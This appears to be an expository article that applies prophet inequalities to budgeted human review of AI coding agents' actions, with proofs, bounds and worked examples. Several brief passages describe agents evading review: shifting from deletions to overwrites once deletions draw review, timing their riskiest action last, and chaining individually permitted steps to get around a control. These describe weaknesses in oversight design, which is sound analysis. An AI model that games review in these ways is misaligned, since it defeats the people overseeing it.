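# Prophet inequalities as guarantees for limited human review of AI actions

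## The review problem and the prophet it is compared with

A prophet inequality is a theorem about choosing among options that arrive one at a time. It compares a gambler, who must take or leave each option on the spot and knows only how likely the good ones are, with a prophet, who sees the whole sequence before choosing. The theorem guarantees that a gambler with a suitable rule can win, on average, at least a certain share of what the prophet wins. Companies that run AI agents face the same kind of choice, because people can check only some of the agents' proposed actions and must pick which to check while more are still coming in.

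Suppose a company's coding agents (AI programs that write code and run commands on their own) propose 1,000 actions a day, such as editing files, installing packages, changing databases and deploying releases, and the staff can review only 50. This pressure exists in practice. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, and points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents write more. Jarmak calls the choice of what to send to a person "a budgeted online decision", where "online" means that each decision must be made before the rest of the input arrives.

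Prophet inequalities grew out of optimal stopping, the part of probability theory concerned with when to act. *Recent Developments in Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Foncea and colleagues, 2018) traces the classic inequality to Krengel, Sucheston and Garling in the late 1970s. Interest revived after 2007, when researchers noticed a link to pricing. A shop with one item left can post a price and sell to the first customer willing to pay it, which amounts to accepting the first offer above a threshold. Designing such prices has since been shown to be equivalent to designing stopping rules. A review threshold works the same way, with expected harm in place of the customer's offer, so an action gets a review if its expected harm is high enough.

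### The model

Call the number of actions n and the review budget k, so that n = 1,000 and k = 50. (Where reviews differ in length, the budget is a stock of reviewing time instead.) Action t arrives with a value v_t, which is the harm that a review of this action is expected to avert, given what is known when it arrives. The value is never negative. The rule then sets x_t = 1 to spend a review or x_t = 0 to let the action go, and the x's may add up to at most k. Over the day the rule collects

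ALG = v_1·x_1 + v_2·x_2 + … + v_n·x_n.

Jiang, Ma and Zhang (2022) study this model in the abstract in *Tightness without Counterexamples*. A decision maker has k slots, and n candidates arrive in sequence, each with a value drawn from a known distribution. The decision maker sees each candidate's value on arrival and must immediately give the candidate a slot or reject it. Reading the slots as human reviews is an inference. The theorem doesn't depend on what a slot represents, but its guarantee carries over only if the company's review desk meets its conditions.

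Decisions in the model are irrevocable, so x_t cannot change once action t + 1 arrives. This fits a coding agent, because by then an unreviewed command has already run and the time spent on a review cannot be recovered. Other models let a decision wait. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), several agents share one person who answers at most one question per period. A question stays open until the person answers it, and meanwhile the agent can work on other parts of its task, or withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), social media posts wait in a queue for a human moderator, and a harmful post keeps doing damage while it waits.

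If waiting caused no problems, a company could hold all 1,000 actions until evening and review the worst 50, without needing a prophet inequality. The theorems matter to the extent that delay causes problems.

### What happens to the other 950

The value of a review depends on the default, which is what happens to an action that nobody reviews. Under automatic approval, the action runs, so a review is worth the probability that the action is harmful times the damage it would do, assuming for now that the reviewer always judges correctly. Under automatic refusal, the action does not run, so a review can recover useful work but prevents no harm.

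The two defaults can rank the same actions in opposite order. Suppose an agent proposes a database migration with a 2% chance of destroying data worth $100,000, and a small bug fix with a 0.1% chance of doing $1,000 of damage. If they do no harm, the migration is worth $300 to the company and the bug fix is worth $500.

| Action | Value of a review under automatic approval | Value of a review under automatic refusal | Value if the system picks the cheaper default for each action |
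|---|---|---|---|
| Database migration | $2,000 | $294 | $294 (refuse) |
| Bug fix | $1 | $499.50 | $1 (approve) |

With automatic approval the migration deserves the review by a factor of 2,000. With automatic refusal the bug fix should go first.

The last column follows Lykouris and Weng, in whose model a platform keeps or removes each unreviewed post, whichever has the smaller expected loss. A review is then worth the smaller of the two expected losses. An action that is almost certainly malicious therefore has a low review value, because the system can refuse it without review. Human review is most valuable where the automatic choice might well be wrong. Lykouris and Weng add that these need not be the cases whose average harm is closest to the threshold between keeping and removing, since reviewing a type of post whose harm varies widely can be more useful than reviewing a borderline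 type whose harm is predictable.

Gates on coding agents usually work differently. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes them as pausing risky actions for a person and letting the rest run. Letting unreviewed actions run is called automatic approval, and it is the default from here on unless otherwise stated. Under this default, once the fiftieth review has been used, every later action runs, however alarming it looks.

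Counting only the gain over a default also has a precedent in public administration. The closest published application appears to be *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026), which studies caseworkers who can override algorithmic recommendations only a limited number of times.

### The prophet and the competitive ratio

The prophet is an imaginary reviewer with the same 50 reviews who knows all 1,000 values before the day begins. The prophet's best plan is simply to review the 50 actions with the largest values. Write OFF for their total, after "offline optimum", the other common name for the benchmark. The competitive ratio of a rule is then

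the smallest value of E[ALG] / E[OFF] over all the streams that the theorem permits,

where E stands for the average over chance. A stream, in this sense, is a list of probability distributions, one for each action's value. Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2025), in *Prophet Inequalities*, a draft textbook, set the same standard: the inequality must hold for every number of arrivals and every list of distributions.

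So the ratio is a worst case over the distributions, which an adversary may pick, but an average over the values drawn at random from them. For example, suppose one review is left and two actions are still to come, each with a value of $100, $200 or $300 with equal probability, independently of the other. A threshold rule spends a review when an action's value reaches a set level. A sensible one here reviews the first action if its value is at least $200 and otherwise saves the review for the second. This rule averts $233 on average and the prophet averts $244, so the rule gets about 95% of the prophet's value on this stream.

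On a day when the $200 action comes first and the $300 action second, though, the rule gets only two thirds of what the prophet gets. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the average over many such days, not any single day. The 95% is also not the rule's competitive ratio, because the adversary could have picked distributions on which the rule does worse. For a single review and independent values, the best guarantee that holds for every choice of distributions is one half.

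Ordinary competitive analysis, the standard way for computer scientists to judge online algorithms, is harsher because it assumes no distribution and requires the ratio to hold on every sequence of inputs. Suppose the first action is worth $1 and an adversary decides what follows. If a rule without randomness uses its last review on the first action, the adversary sends a second one worth $1 million, and the rule gets a millionth of the prophet's total. If the rule saves the review, the adversary sends nothing more, and the rule gets zero. No such rule can guarantee any fixed share of the prophet's total. Knowing the distributions makes a figure like one half possible, which is why much of what follows depends on whether the company really knows them.

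The prophet's foresight is also limited in a way that matters for safety, because the prophet knows each action's expected value but not which actions will actually cause harm. Suppose a reviewer can check fifty of 1,000 actions that look exactly alike, each with a 1% chance of doing $10,000 of damage. Each review averts $100 of damage on average. The prophet therefore averts $5,000 on average, and so does any rule that uses its whole budget, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. The expected damage without review was $100,000, so $95,000 of it remains. Someone who could see which actions were bad would need only about ten reviews to prevent all the damage.

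Lykouris and Weng use a benchmark of that stronger kind, an omniscient moderator who keeps every benign post and removes every harmful one. Because this moderator has unlimited capacity, comparing a policy with it cannot show whether the policy uses its reviews well, so they add a second benchmark with limited capacity. A prophet ratio measures only how well a rule uses its reviews, given its risk estimates. Better estimates would help both the rule and the prophet, and might avert far more harm than a better rule would.

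Other work on deferring to humans uses a benchmark without foresight. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), each query either gets a language model's answer or joins a queue for human experts. The paper measures regret, the system's extra loss compared with the best policy that knows how accurate the model is at each level of confidence but cannot see the future. Low regret means that the system lost little while learning those accuracies. A prophet ratio measures how much harm gets through for lack of foresight, which this regret leaves out.

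### What the guarantees assume

Six assumptions do most of the work, and a review desk can violate every one of them.

The rule can use the distributions, which are known before the day starts. *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (2019) describes full knowledge as the typical assumption and studies what a gambler can do with samples instead. At best, a company has samples, because it has only logs of past actions, and the agents that produced them may have changed.

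The values are independent, so one action's value carries no information about the next. The lecture notes *4.5 Proofs of the basic Prophet Inequality* (Ma, 2025) show where a standard proof requires independence. Whether a review is still available when action t arrives depends only on earlier values, so under independence the chance of having one left is the same whether action t is trivial or disastrous. Actions by agents that run on the same model can violate this assumption. If a misleading instruction causes all the agents to err at once, dangerous actions arrive in a cluster, and the first few may exhaust the review budget before the worst one appears.

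The model assumes that the risks in the stream do not change in response to reviewing. If agents learn that deletions draw a review and start overwriting files instead, the distributions used to set the threshold no longer describe the actions that arrive. Not knowing the order of arrival is a smaller problem, because, as Correa and colleagues note in the textbook, a suitable fixed threshold for a single choice keeps its guarantee even in the worst order.

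Each value v_t is visible when its action arrives. Because v_t is an expectation, nobody has to know whether the action is harmful, but the estimate of the risk has to be right, which is a strong requirement. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system sees only a confidence level, and it can learn how often answers at that level are correct only from the queries it sends to experts. An answer it accepts yields no label, so early overconfidence can go uncorrected. Similarly, an approval rule that never reviews package installations gets no labels to correct its estimate of their risk.

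The model values a day's reviews at the sum of their separate values, which overcounts when two actions belong to one plan. Suppose one command copies a password into a file, a later one uploads the file, and together they would cause $10,000 of damage. Reviewing either command stops the loss, so each review is worth $10,000 on its own, but reviewing both averts $10,000, not the $20,000 the model counts. The sum can also be too low. Jarmak describes sequences in which each step is permitted but the steps together get around a control, so a rule that scores one action at a time may not score any step high enough for review.

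Finally, the model assumes that the reviewer does not tire, so the fiftieth review averts as much harm as the first would have on the same action. Turan instead simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the load grows. In that simulation, sending every action to the reviewer lets more danger through than sending only some.

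## One review left for many actions

By late afternoon the company has used 49 of its 50 reviews, and 200 actions are still to come. The staff can review only one of them, and they learn each action's value only when it arrives. The original prophet inequality covers this case. More reviews allow better guarantees, but the full argument for a single review fits on a page.

Let v_1, …, v_n be the remaining values, non-negative and independent, and let OFF be the largest of them, which is what the prophet collects with one review. The theorem states that some rule achieves

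E[ALG] ≥ ½ · E[OFF]

for every n and every list of distributions, and that no constant above ½ would hold for all of them. Krengel and Sucheston (1977), in *Semiamarts and finite values*, first published a result of this kind, and in a longer paper the next year they credited the sharp constant to the mathematician D. J. H. Garling. Then Samuel-Cahn (1984), in *Comparison of threshold stop rules and maximum for independent nonnegative random variables*, showed that a very simple rule is enough. The staff fix one threshold before the first action arrives and review the first action that reaches it.

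*Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2012) gives the easiest threshold to work with, which is half the expected maximum. If the largest of the 200 remaining values is $4,000 on average, the staff review the first action worth at least $2,000, and on average they avert at least $2,000 of harm.

### Why the threshold secures half

The threshold T is ½ · E[OFF], and p is the probability that at least one action reaches it, in which case the staff use their review. The value of the reviewed action consists of the first T dollars and the surplus above T.

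The staff collect the first T dollars whenever they use the review. On average that brings in p · T.

The surplus takes more work. Write (v_t − T)⁺ for the surplus of action t, meaning v_t − T if that is positive and zero otherwise. The staff collect it only if they still have the review when action t arrives. Let A_t be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Then

E[A_t · (v_t − T)⁺] = P(A_t = 1) · E[(v_t − T)⁺].  **← independence**

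Only this line needs independence. The values before t determine whether the review is still available at t, so if dangerous actions arrived in clusters, the right-hand side would be too high.

The chance of still having the review at action t is at least the chance of still having it at the end of the day, which is 1 − p. So the expected surplus, added up over all actions, is at least

(1 − p) · (E[(v_1 − T)⁺] + … + E[(v_n − T)⁺]).

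The surpluses of all the actions together come to at least the surplus of the largest one, which is at least OFF − T. On average that is E[OFF] − T, and this equals T because T is half of E[OFF]. Putting the two parts together,

E[ALG] ≥ p · T + (1 − p) · T = T = ½ · E[OFF].

The probability p drops out, so nobody has to know it. If the staff use the review almost every day, they collect T almost every day. If they often finish the day without using it, they usually still have it when a very dangerous action arrives late in the day.

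*Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the threshold can be set from the expected maximum alone, which here is how bad the worst remaining action is on average. A company doesn't need a distribution for each action, although the theorem's statement suggests it does. Estimating the expected maximum from past logs still introduces errors.

That number can be somewhat wrong. Samuel-Cahn's own threshold was the median of OFF, the level that the day's largest value exceeds on half of all days. Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, derives both thresholds from one formula. For any fixed threshold τ that OFF exceeds with probability p,

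E[ALG] ≥ ½ · E[OFF] + (1 − 2p) · (½ · E[OFF] − τ).

The last term is zero when the threshold is the median, where p = ½, and when it is half the mean. Between those two thresholds, the term's two factors have the same sign, so it is never negative and the guarantee holds. Suppose the worst action of the day has a median value of $1,000 and a mean of $4,000, because a few days are very bad. Then any threshold from $1,000 to $2,000 keeps the guarantee.

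A drawback of a fixed threshold is that staff can end the day without using the review. In the earlier example, two actions are each worth $100, $200 or $300 with equal probability. The prophet averts $244 on average, so the threshold is $122, and the rule averts $222. The better rule from that example, which always uses a leftover review on the last action, averts $233. The $11 difference comes entirely from days when both actions are worth $100 and so fall below the threshold.

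When the staff know the order of arrival and all the distributions, they can do as well as any rule can. Ma computes the optimal thresholds backwards from the end of the day. Let J_t be the expected value of holding the review just before action t arrives, with J_{n+1} = 0 because a review is worthless after the last action. Then

J_t = E[max(v_t, J_{t+1})],

and the staff review action t if v_t is at least J_{t+1}, the value of keeping the review for later. These thresholds fall as the day goes on. In the example they are $200 for the first action and zero for the second. The rule is never worse than a fixed threshold, and on many streams it is clearly better, but its worst-case guarantee is still one half.

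### A stream on which no rule does better

Suppose two actions remain. The first is a change to access permissions, and reviewing it is worth $1,000. The second is the nightly release. On one night in 100, the release changes the payment system, and reviewing it is worth $100,000. On the other nights, a review could not improve the release, so it is worth nothing. In units of $1,000, reviewing the first action is worth 1 for certain, and reviewing the second is worth 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise.

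The prophet reviews the release on the rare bad night and the permission change on all the others, which gives

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

The staff only have to decide whether to review the permission change. Reviewing it gets them 1, and saving the review for the release gets them 0.01 × 100 = 1 on average. Choosing between the two by coin toss also gives 1 on average, so every sensible rule gets 1/1.99 of the prophet's value, or about 50.3%. *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* (Arsenis and Kleinberg, 2022) gives the general version, in which the second value is 1/ε with probability ε. The prophet expects 2 − ε and any online rule at most 1, so the ratio approaches one half as the bad night becomes rarer and worse.

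The staff in this example know both distributions exactly, so more data about past releases would not help them. They lack information about tonight's release when they decide on the permission change. If developers announced payment releases in the morning, the staff would match the prophet.

The guarantee depends on how rare the big cases are. *Prophet Inequalities with Delayed and Uncertain Acceptance* (Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows this for all-or-nothing values, where each action is worth a fixed amount with some probability and otherwise zero. If none of those probabilities is below p, the staff can secure 1/(2 − p) of the prophet's value, and this bound is exact. The guarantee is the 50.3% above when p = 0.01, 57% when p = 0.25, and 67% when p = 0.5. The staff therefore risk losing about half the prophet's value only when large risks are rare, and a desk whose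 serious cases are common loses less.

Rules with nearly the same average can still treat the payment releases very differently. Half the expected maximum is 0.995 here, so the staff would review the permission change every night and never look at a payment release, which an average alone does not reveal. Zhang also analyses a threshold that the staff draw at random each day, from the distribution of OFF. With that rule, for every level z,

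P(ALG > z) ≥ ½ · P(OFF > z).

The staff are then at least half as likely as the prophet to avert a harm above any given size. In the example, if a coin toss breaks ties, they review half of the payment releases and their average drops only from $1,000 to $995, which looks like a good trade for a safety team.

### What better arrival conditions are worth

The bad example works only because the rare, large risk comes last. If the company can rule out that order, the guarantee improves. *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (Peng and Tang, 2026) lists the best known bounds for four ways actions can arrive. The table follows that list except for random order, where Feng and colleagues have since proved a slightly better bound. All the rows assume independent values and a single review.

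| How the actions arrive | Best guarantee proved | No rule can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| In an order fixed by an adversary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In a uniformly random order | 0.6902 | 0.7235 |
| In an order the reviewer chooses | 0.74500001 | 0.74544 |
| All values drawn from one distribution | 0.74544 | 0.74544 |

**One distribution.** Values are i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed, when each is a separate draw from the same distribution. No particular action can then be the rare dangerous one, because every action has the same chance of being it. Hill and Kertz worked out the exact constant for each number of actions in 1982, and in 1986 Kertz found its limit for long streams. The prophet's expected value is at most 1 + α times that of the best rule, where α solves

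∫₀¹ dy / (y − y · ln y + α) = 1.

This gives α ≈ 0.3415, and 1/1.3415 ≈ 0.745. In 2017 Correa, Foncea and three co-authors gave a rule that reaches this constant for every number of actions. Each of its thresholds is a quantile, the level that a new action exceeds with a set probability.

The thresholds have to change during the day. Benomar, Baudry and Perchet (2024) note in *Lookback Prophet Inequalities*, in their review of earlier work, that a single fixed threshold cannot guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, even for i.i.d. values. The staff can hold out for something serious early on, but they should accept almost anything near the end.

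Feng and colleagues turn this into a rule that a review desk could run with almost no data. Let t be the fraction of the day that has passed, with actions arriving at random times. The staff review the first action whose value exceeds

(1 − t) · E[OFF].

If the expected maximum is $4,000, the threshold falls in a straight line from $4,000 at the start of the day to zero at the end. For i.i.d. values, this threshold guarantees 69% of the prophet's value. One that falls slowly at first and faster later guarantees 74.19%. Knowing the whole distribution would raise the guarantee only to 74.54%, so for this problem the expected maximum is nearly all the company needs to know.

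The values at a real review desk might be close to i.i.d. if many copies of one agent worked through similar tickets from a common pool and their mistakes were unrelated. They are clearly not i.i.d. on a day that ends with a release.

**Random order.** The actions may differ in kind, but every order of arrival is equally likely. In the release example, the release would arrive first half of the time, and the staff could then do as well as the prophet. Their average would be (1 + 1.99)/2 = 1.495, or 75% of the prophet's. Other streams give a lower percentage in random order. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Prophet Secretary and Matching*, proved a guarantee of 68.8% for a rule that uses all the distributions. Feng and colleagues then reached 69.02% with a rule that uses only the expected maximum. No rule that learns the order as the actions arrive can guarantee more than 72.35%, so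 the best possible guarantee lies between those last two figures, but its exact value is still unknown.

Requests from many teams that don't coordinate might arrive in roughly random order. But this assumption is fragile for AI agents, because an agent that can choose when to act can put its riskiest action last, and then only the guarantee of one half holds.

**An order the reviewer chooses.** The staff know each action's distribution but not its value. They choose which action to look at next, see its value, and must review it or let it go before they look at another. An overnight batch of agent jobs could work this way. The company knows that one job is a database migration and another updates documentation, and it decides which to start first. It learns how risky a job is only when the agent proposes its final command. In the release example, the staff should run the release first. If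 it touches payments, they review it, and otherwise they still have the review for the permission change. This gives them the prophet's full 1.99.

With many jobs, the best order is much harder to find. Peng and Tang cite a proof that computing the optimal policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for it, even when each value can take only three levels. Their own algorithm avoids that computation. It draws a random starting time for each job, from a distribution that depends on the job, and gives each job a threshold that depends on its starting time. They tune both so that a job with a given value gets the review with probability exactly 0.745 times the chance that it is the most dangerous job of the night. Adding this up over all jobs gives

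P(ALG > v) = 0.745 · P(OFF > v)

for every level v, so the guarantee again holds at every size of harm as well as on average. The previous record, from 2023, was 72.58%. The new figure is less than 0.0005 below the ceiling, which is the i.i.d. constant, because choosing an order gains nothing when all the values have the same distribution.

Choosing the order of the actions, instead of facing an adversarial order, raises the guarantee from 50% to 74.5% without adding reviewers. For a company that already schedules its agents' jobs, this is probably the cheapest improvement available.

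### Going back to an action that has already run

The analysis so far assumes that staff cannot review an action later if they first pass over it. This is often too strict. A late review can still avert part of the harm if the company can revert a code change or restore a deleted table from a backup.

Benomar and colleagues model this with decay functions. If an action was worth x when it arrived, a review j steps later recovers D_j(x), which never grows as j increases. When the staff finally use their review, they can spend it on the current action at full value or on any earlier one at its reduced value. The guarantee depends on a single number γ, the smallest share D_j(x)/x over all values and all waiting times. For actions in a fixed order, the best possible guarantee is exactly

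1/(2 − γ).

The staff can achieve this guarantee with a single threshold, set so that the day's largest value stays below it with probability 1/(2 − γ). If no action reaches the threshold, they go back at the end of the day to the worst action they passed over. With γ = 0, the guarantee is the classical one half. It rises to 67% if a late review always recovers at least half of the value, and to 91% if it always recovers 90%.

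A variant of the release example shows why the guarantee for half-recoverable actions is no better than 67%. Suppose reviewing the permission change is worth 1, and reviewing the release is worth 50.5 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. Reviewing the permission change at once gives 1. Waiting also gives 1 on average, with 0.01 × 50.5 from cases where the release is bad and 0.99 × 0.5 from going back to the permission change when it is not. The prophet's expected value is 1.495, so either choice gets about 67% of it. In random order, the guarantee for γ = ½ is higher, between about 74% and 81% by the formulas of Benomar and colleagues.

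The staff may not need to watch the stream at all. If they wait until the end of the day and review the worst action, they get a share γ of the prophet's value without setting a threshold or estimating what is still to come. At γ = 0.9, this audit gets 90%, almost as much as the 91% from the best rule for live review.

The weak point is that γ is a minimum, so one kind of action that nobody can undo, such as sending a password to an outside server, reduces it to zero for the whole stream. Benomar and colleagues prove that the worst-case guarantee is then the same as without lookback. The same happens if the recoverable share shrinks toward zero over time, say by 5% per step, because an adversary can insert a long run of harmless actions after each dangerous one until almost nothing is left to recover.

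This suggests that the company could leave reversible actions to an evening audit and keep its live review for irreversible ones, although this is an inference and not part of the theorem. Lookback would then describe the audit queue for code changes under version control, where γ may well be high, and the classical theorem would describe the rest.

If the company instead pauses the agent before the action runs, a late review still averts all of the harm, and the company loses only time. If waiting j steps costs c_j dollars, then D_j(x) = x − c_j. For small x the cost can use up the entire value, so γ is again zero and the worst-case ratio does not improve. The ratio is misleading here, because if reviewing the worst action of the day is worth $100,000 and holding it until evening costs $50, the staff can wait and lose almost nothing. But the company doesn't know in advance which action to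 hold, so it would have to pause many agents and pay for each one, and the model includes only the cost of holding the action that the staff finally review.

### Reviews that take time and may find nothing

A review also takes time, and other actions run unreviewed while the reviewer is busy. In the simplest version, one reviewer handles one action at a time, always gets its full value, and is free again afterward. Ma shows that the optimal rule still secures half of what a prophet gets, provided each review keeps the prophet busy for just as long. This is close to an ordinary approval queue with one person on duty, if requests that arrive while that person is busy go through by default.

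Martinez and colleagues add the possibility that the effort fails. Their examples are flat hunting and journal submissions, but the model also resembles a security engineer who investigates alerts about agents. When an alert arrives, the engineer sees how much harm an investigation would avert if the alert were real, and must investigate or let it pass. An investigation takes a random amount of time, during which d other alerts go by on average. At the end, the engineer learns whether the alert is real, which it is with a known probability. If it is real, the engineer collects its value and the process stops, as it would if fixing one confirmed problem took up the rest of the shift. If it is a false alarm, the engineer goes back to the stream of alerts.

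Against a prophet who also knows which alerts are real, the best guarantee is exactly

1/(d + 2).

With no delay this is one half. With ten missed alerts per investigation it is one twelfth, or about 8%. In the worst case, the first alert is certainly real and worth 100. Another 1,100 alerts follow, each almost certainly false but worth so much if real that its expected value is 1. With d = 10 the engineer has time to investigate only about 100 of these, so pursuing them has an expected value of about 100, the same as taking the first alert. The prophet picks a real later alert if there is one and takes the first alert otherwise, for an expected value of about 1,200.

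That prophet knows more than the one used so far. Martinez and colleagues also study a weaker prophet, who knows all the values but not which alerts are real, and who loses as much time on each investigation as the engineer does. The engineer is guaranteed one half of what this prophet gets, however long investigations take. So the fall from one half to one twelfth comes from not knowing which alerts are real and from the time lost in finding out, rather than from choosing alerts badly.

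In this model, false alarms lower the guarantee only because checking them takes time. If the engineer could dismiss a false alarm instantly, d would be zero and the guarantee would be one half, even against the prophet who knows which alerts are real. A faster first check therefore raises the guarantee, from 8% to 25% if it cuts the number of missed alerts from ten to two.

All of this assumes that the outcomes of investigations are independent. Martinez and colleagues show that the guarantee drops drastically when the outcomes are correlated. Agents that share a model could easily produce correlated outcomes, for instance if they all had the same harmless behavior that triggered false alarms.

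## A daily quota of equal reviews

The staff start the day with 50 reviews for the 1,000 actions to come. Every review takes the same time, and the other assumptions are unchanged. The staff can now count on at least 86% of the prophet's value, compared with half when they had one review, even if an adversary picks the distributions and the order of arrival.

Alaei (2011), in *Bayesian Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that with k reviews some rule secures at least

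1 − 1/√(k + 3)

of the prophet's value. This is 0.5 for one review, 0.67 for six and 0.9 for 97.

### Why a larger quota loses less

Alaei's rule starts from a threshold T, set so that on average exactly k of the day's actions exceed it. If the 1,000 actions are alike, each has a 5% chance of exceeding T. The number that exceed it each day has a standard deviation of about 7, so it usually lies between 43 and 57. On busy days the reviews run out before some of these actions arrive. An average of 2.7 actions a day miss review this way, or 5.5% of the quota. With a single review, and a threshold that one action a day exceeds on average, the figure is 37%. The variation grows only with the square root of k, so as a share of the quota it shrinks like 1/√k.

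The guarantee for 50 reviews is 86% rather than 94.5% because reviews run short at the end of the day. If the staff review every action above T until the quota runs out, no review is left for the last action on about half of all days, and an adversary can put the most valuable action last. Alaei's rule therefore holds back some reviews early in the day, so that every action has the same chance γ of being reviewed if it exceeds T. Before each action, the staff compare the number of reviews they have used with a cap. The cap is the smallest number such that, on at least a share γ of days, they have used no more than that many reviews by that point. Below the cap, they review the action if it exceeds T. Above the cap, they let it pass. At the cap, they choose at random between these two, with odds that bring the overall chance to γ. Alaei proves that for γ = 1 − 1/√(k + 3) the cap never reaches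 the quota k, so the rule never calls for a review after the quota has run out.

To see why this secures a share γ of the prophet's value, note that each of the prophet's k reviews brings in at most T plus the action's surplus over T. Hence

OFF ≤ k·T + (v_1 − T)⁺ + … + (v_n − T)⁺.

Since k actions exceed T on average, the right-hand side has the same average as the total value of all actions above T, however many there are. The staff collect the value of each such action with probability γ. This step relies on independence, as the proof for one review did.

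The bound can be improved. In *Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack*, Jiang, Ma and Zhang (2022) kept the form of the rule and found the largest γ that works for every stream.

| Reviews | Bound of Alaei | Constant of Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| 3 | 59.2% | 67.4% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 64.6% | 73.9% |
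| 6 | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| 7 | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| 8 | 69.8% | 78.9% |

These constants are tight against a slightly stronger opponent than the prophet, one who must keep to the budget only on average and so may use 60 reviews on a bad day and 40 on a quiet one. Slightly better guarantees may be possible against the prophet itself. For two reviews, no rule can guarantee more than 62.7%, so the constant could rise by at most 1.2 percentage points. The hardest streams have very many actions, each with the same tiny chance of deserving a review.

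A company should therefore pool its reviews. If five teams each keep ten reviews for their own agents, Alaei's bound guarantees each team 72% of what a prophet with ten reviews would get. A shared desk with 50 reviews is guaranteed 86% of what a prophet with 50 would get. That prophet's total is also larger than the five separate prophets' combined total, because it can move reviews to whichever team needs them most that day.

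The staff also do better if they adjust their threshold during the day. In *Tightness without Counterexamples*, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the staff fix one threshold in the morning and review everything above it, the share they lose in the worst case shrinks only like √(log k / k), compared with 1/√k for rules that adjust. A fixed threshold must be higher so that reviews remain for a dangerous action late in the day. For i.i.d. values, a fixed threshold guarantees the 94.5% calculated above.

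### The optimal rule

Alaei's rule doesn't need the order of arrival. Staff who know the order can do at least as well by extending the backward calculation for a single review, a method called dynamic programming. Let V(τ, k) be the expected value still obtainable with τ actions to come and k reviews left. It is zero if either number is zero. When the next action arrives with value v, the staff can let it go and keep V(τ−1, k), or review it and have v + V(τ−1, k−1). So

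V(τ, k) = E[max(V(τ−1, k), v + V(τ−1, k−1))],

and they should spend a review when

v ≥ V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1).

The right-hand side is the value of having one more review for the rest of the day. For 1,000 actions and 50 reviews, the staff need about 50,000 of these values. A computer can calculate them almost instantly, but knowing the distributions is hard.

Three actions are enough to see the rule at work. Let each value be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in units of $1,000. For such a value, E[max(v, c)] = (1 + c²)/2, which does all the work. With one review,

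V(1, 1) = 0.5

V(2, 1) = E[max(v, 0.5)] = 0.625

V(3, 1) = E[max(v, 0.625)] ≈ 0.695.

The staff review the first action if it is worth at least 0.625, the second if it is worth at least 0.5, and otherwise the third. This rule gets them 0.695 on average, while the prophet, who always picks the largest of the three values, averages 0.75.

With two reviews, the threshold for the first action drops to V(2, 2) − V(2, 1) = 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. The expected total is

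V(3, 2) = 0.625 + E[max(v, 0.375)] ≈ 1.195,

against 1.25 for the prophet, who collects 0.75 from the largest value and 0.5 from the second largest. What happens next depends on the first decision. If the staff used a review, they have one left for two actions and the threshold rises to 0.5. If they didn't, they have a review for each remaining action and the threshold is zero.

### A loss in dollars instead of a share

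In both versions of the example, the staff fall short of the prophet by about 0.055, or $55. The shortfalls match because choosing two of three actions to review is the same task as choosing one to leave out, and the values are symmetric around one half. Yet the competitive ratio on this stream is 92.7% with one review and 95.6% with two.

The shortfall, E[OFF] − E[ALG], is called the regret. It is a loss relative to the prophet, unlike the regret that Saketos and colleagues measure. Under a guarantee on the ratio, the dollar loss can grow with the size of the operation, but a bound on regret caps it. For some streams, the cap doesn't grow with the operation.

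Arlotto and Gurvich (2017) proved in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* that when values are i.i.d. and can take only finitely many levels, the regret of the best rule stays below a constant, however many actions arrive and however many reviews the staff have. The constant depends on the largest value and the probability of the rarest level. Their rule depends only on the ratio of reviews left to actions left. Rules that don't account for how many reviews remain, even if their thresholds change on a fixed schedule, can have regret that grows like √n, where n is the number of actions.

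*The Bayesian Prophet* (Vera and Banerjee, 2019) gave a shorter proof and an explicit constant. Suppose 300 actions are left, each equally likely to be worth $100, $200 or $300, and the staff have 120 reviews. On average, 100 actions of each value will come. The reviews would cover all the $300 actions but only 20 of the $200 ones, which is less than half, so the staff would leave a $200 action unreviewed. With 160 reviews, they could cover 60 of the $200 actions, which is more than half, so they would review one.

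The proof follows the staff through the day and records the value the prophet loses whenever the staff's choice spoils the prophet's plan. The regret is the sum of these losses. With many actions to come, a choice under this rule turns out wrong only if the rest of the day departs far from its average, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of actions left. Mistakes are therefore likely only near the end, and a longer day adds almost nothing to the regret. Vera and Banerjee extend the result to some streams in which the kind of action that arrives next depends on the current one.

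Their bound on the regret is the largest value times the sum of 2/p over all levels except the highest, where p is the probability of a level. In the example this comes to $300 × (6 + 6) = $3,600. With 100,000 actions and 5,000 reviews, the prophet collects about $1.5 million and the bound is 0.24% of that. With 1,000 actions and 50 reviews, the prophet collects about $15,000 and the bound is 24%, which is weaker than the ratio guarantee. (The actual loss would be close to zero, because over 300 actions are worth $300 and the staff can simply wait for them.)

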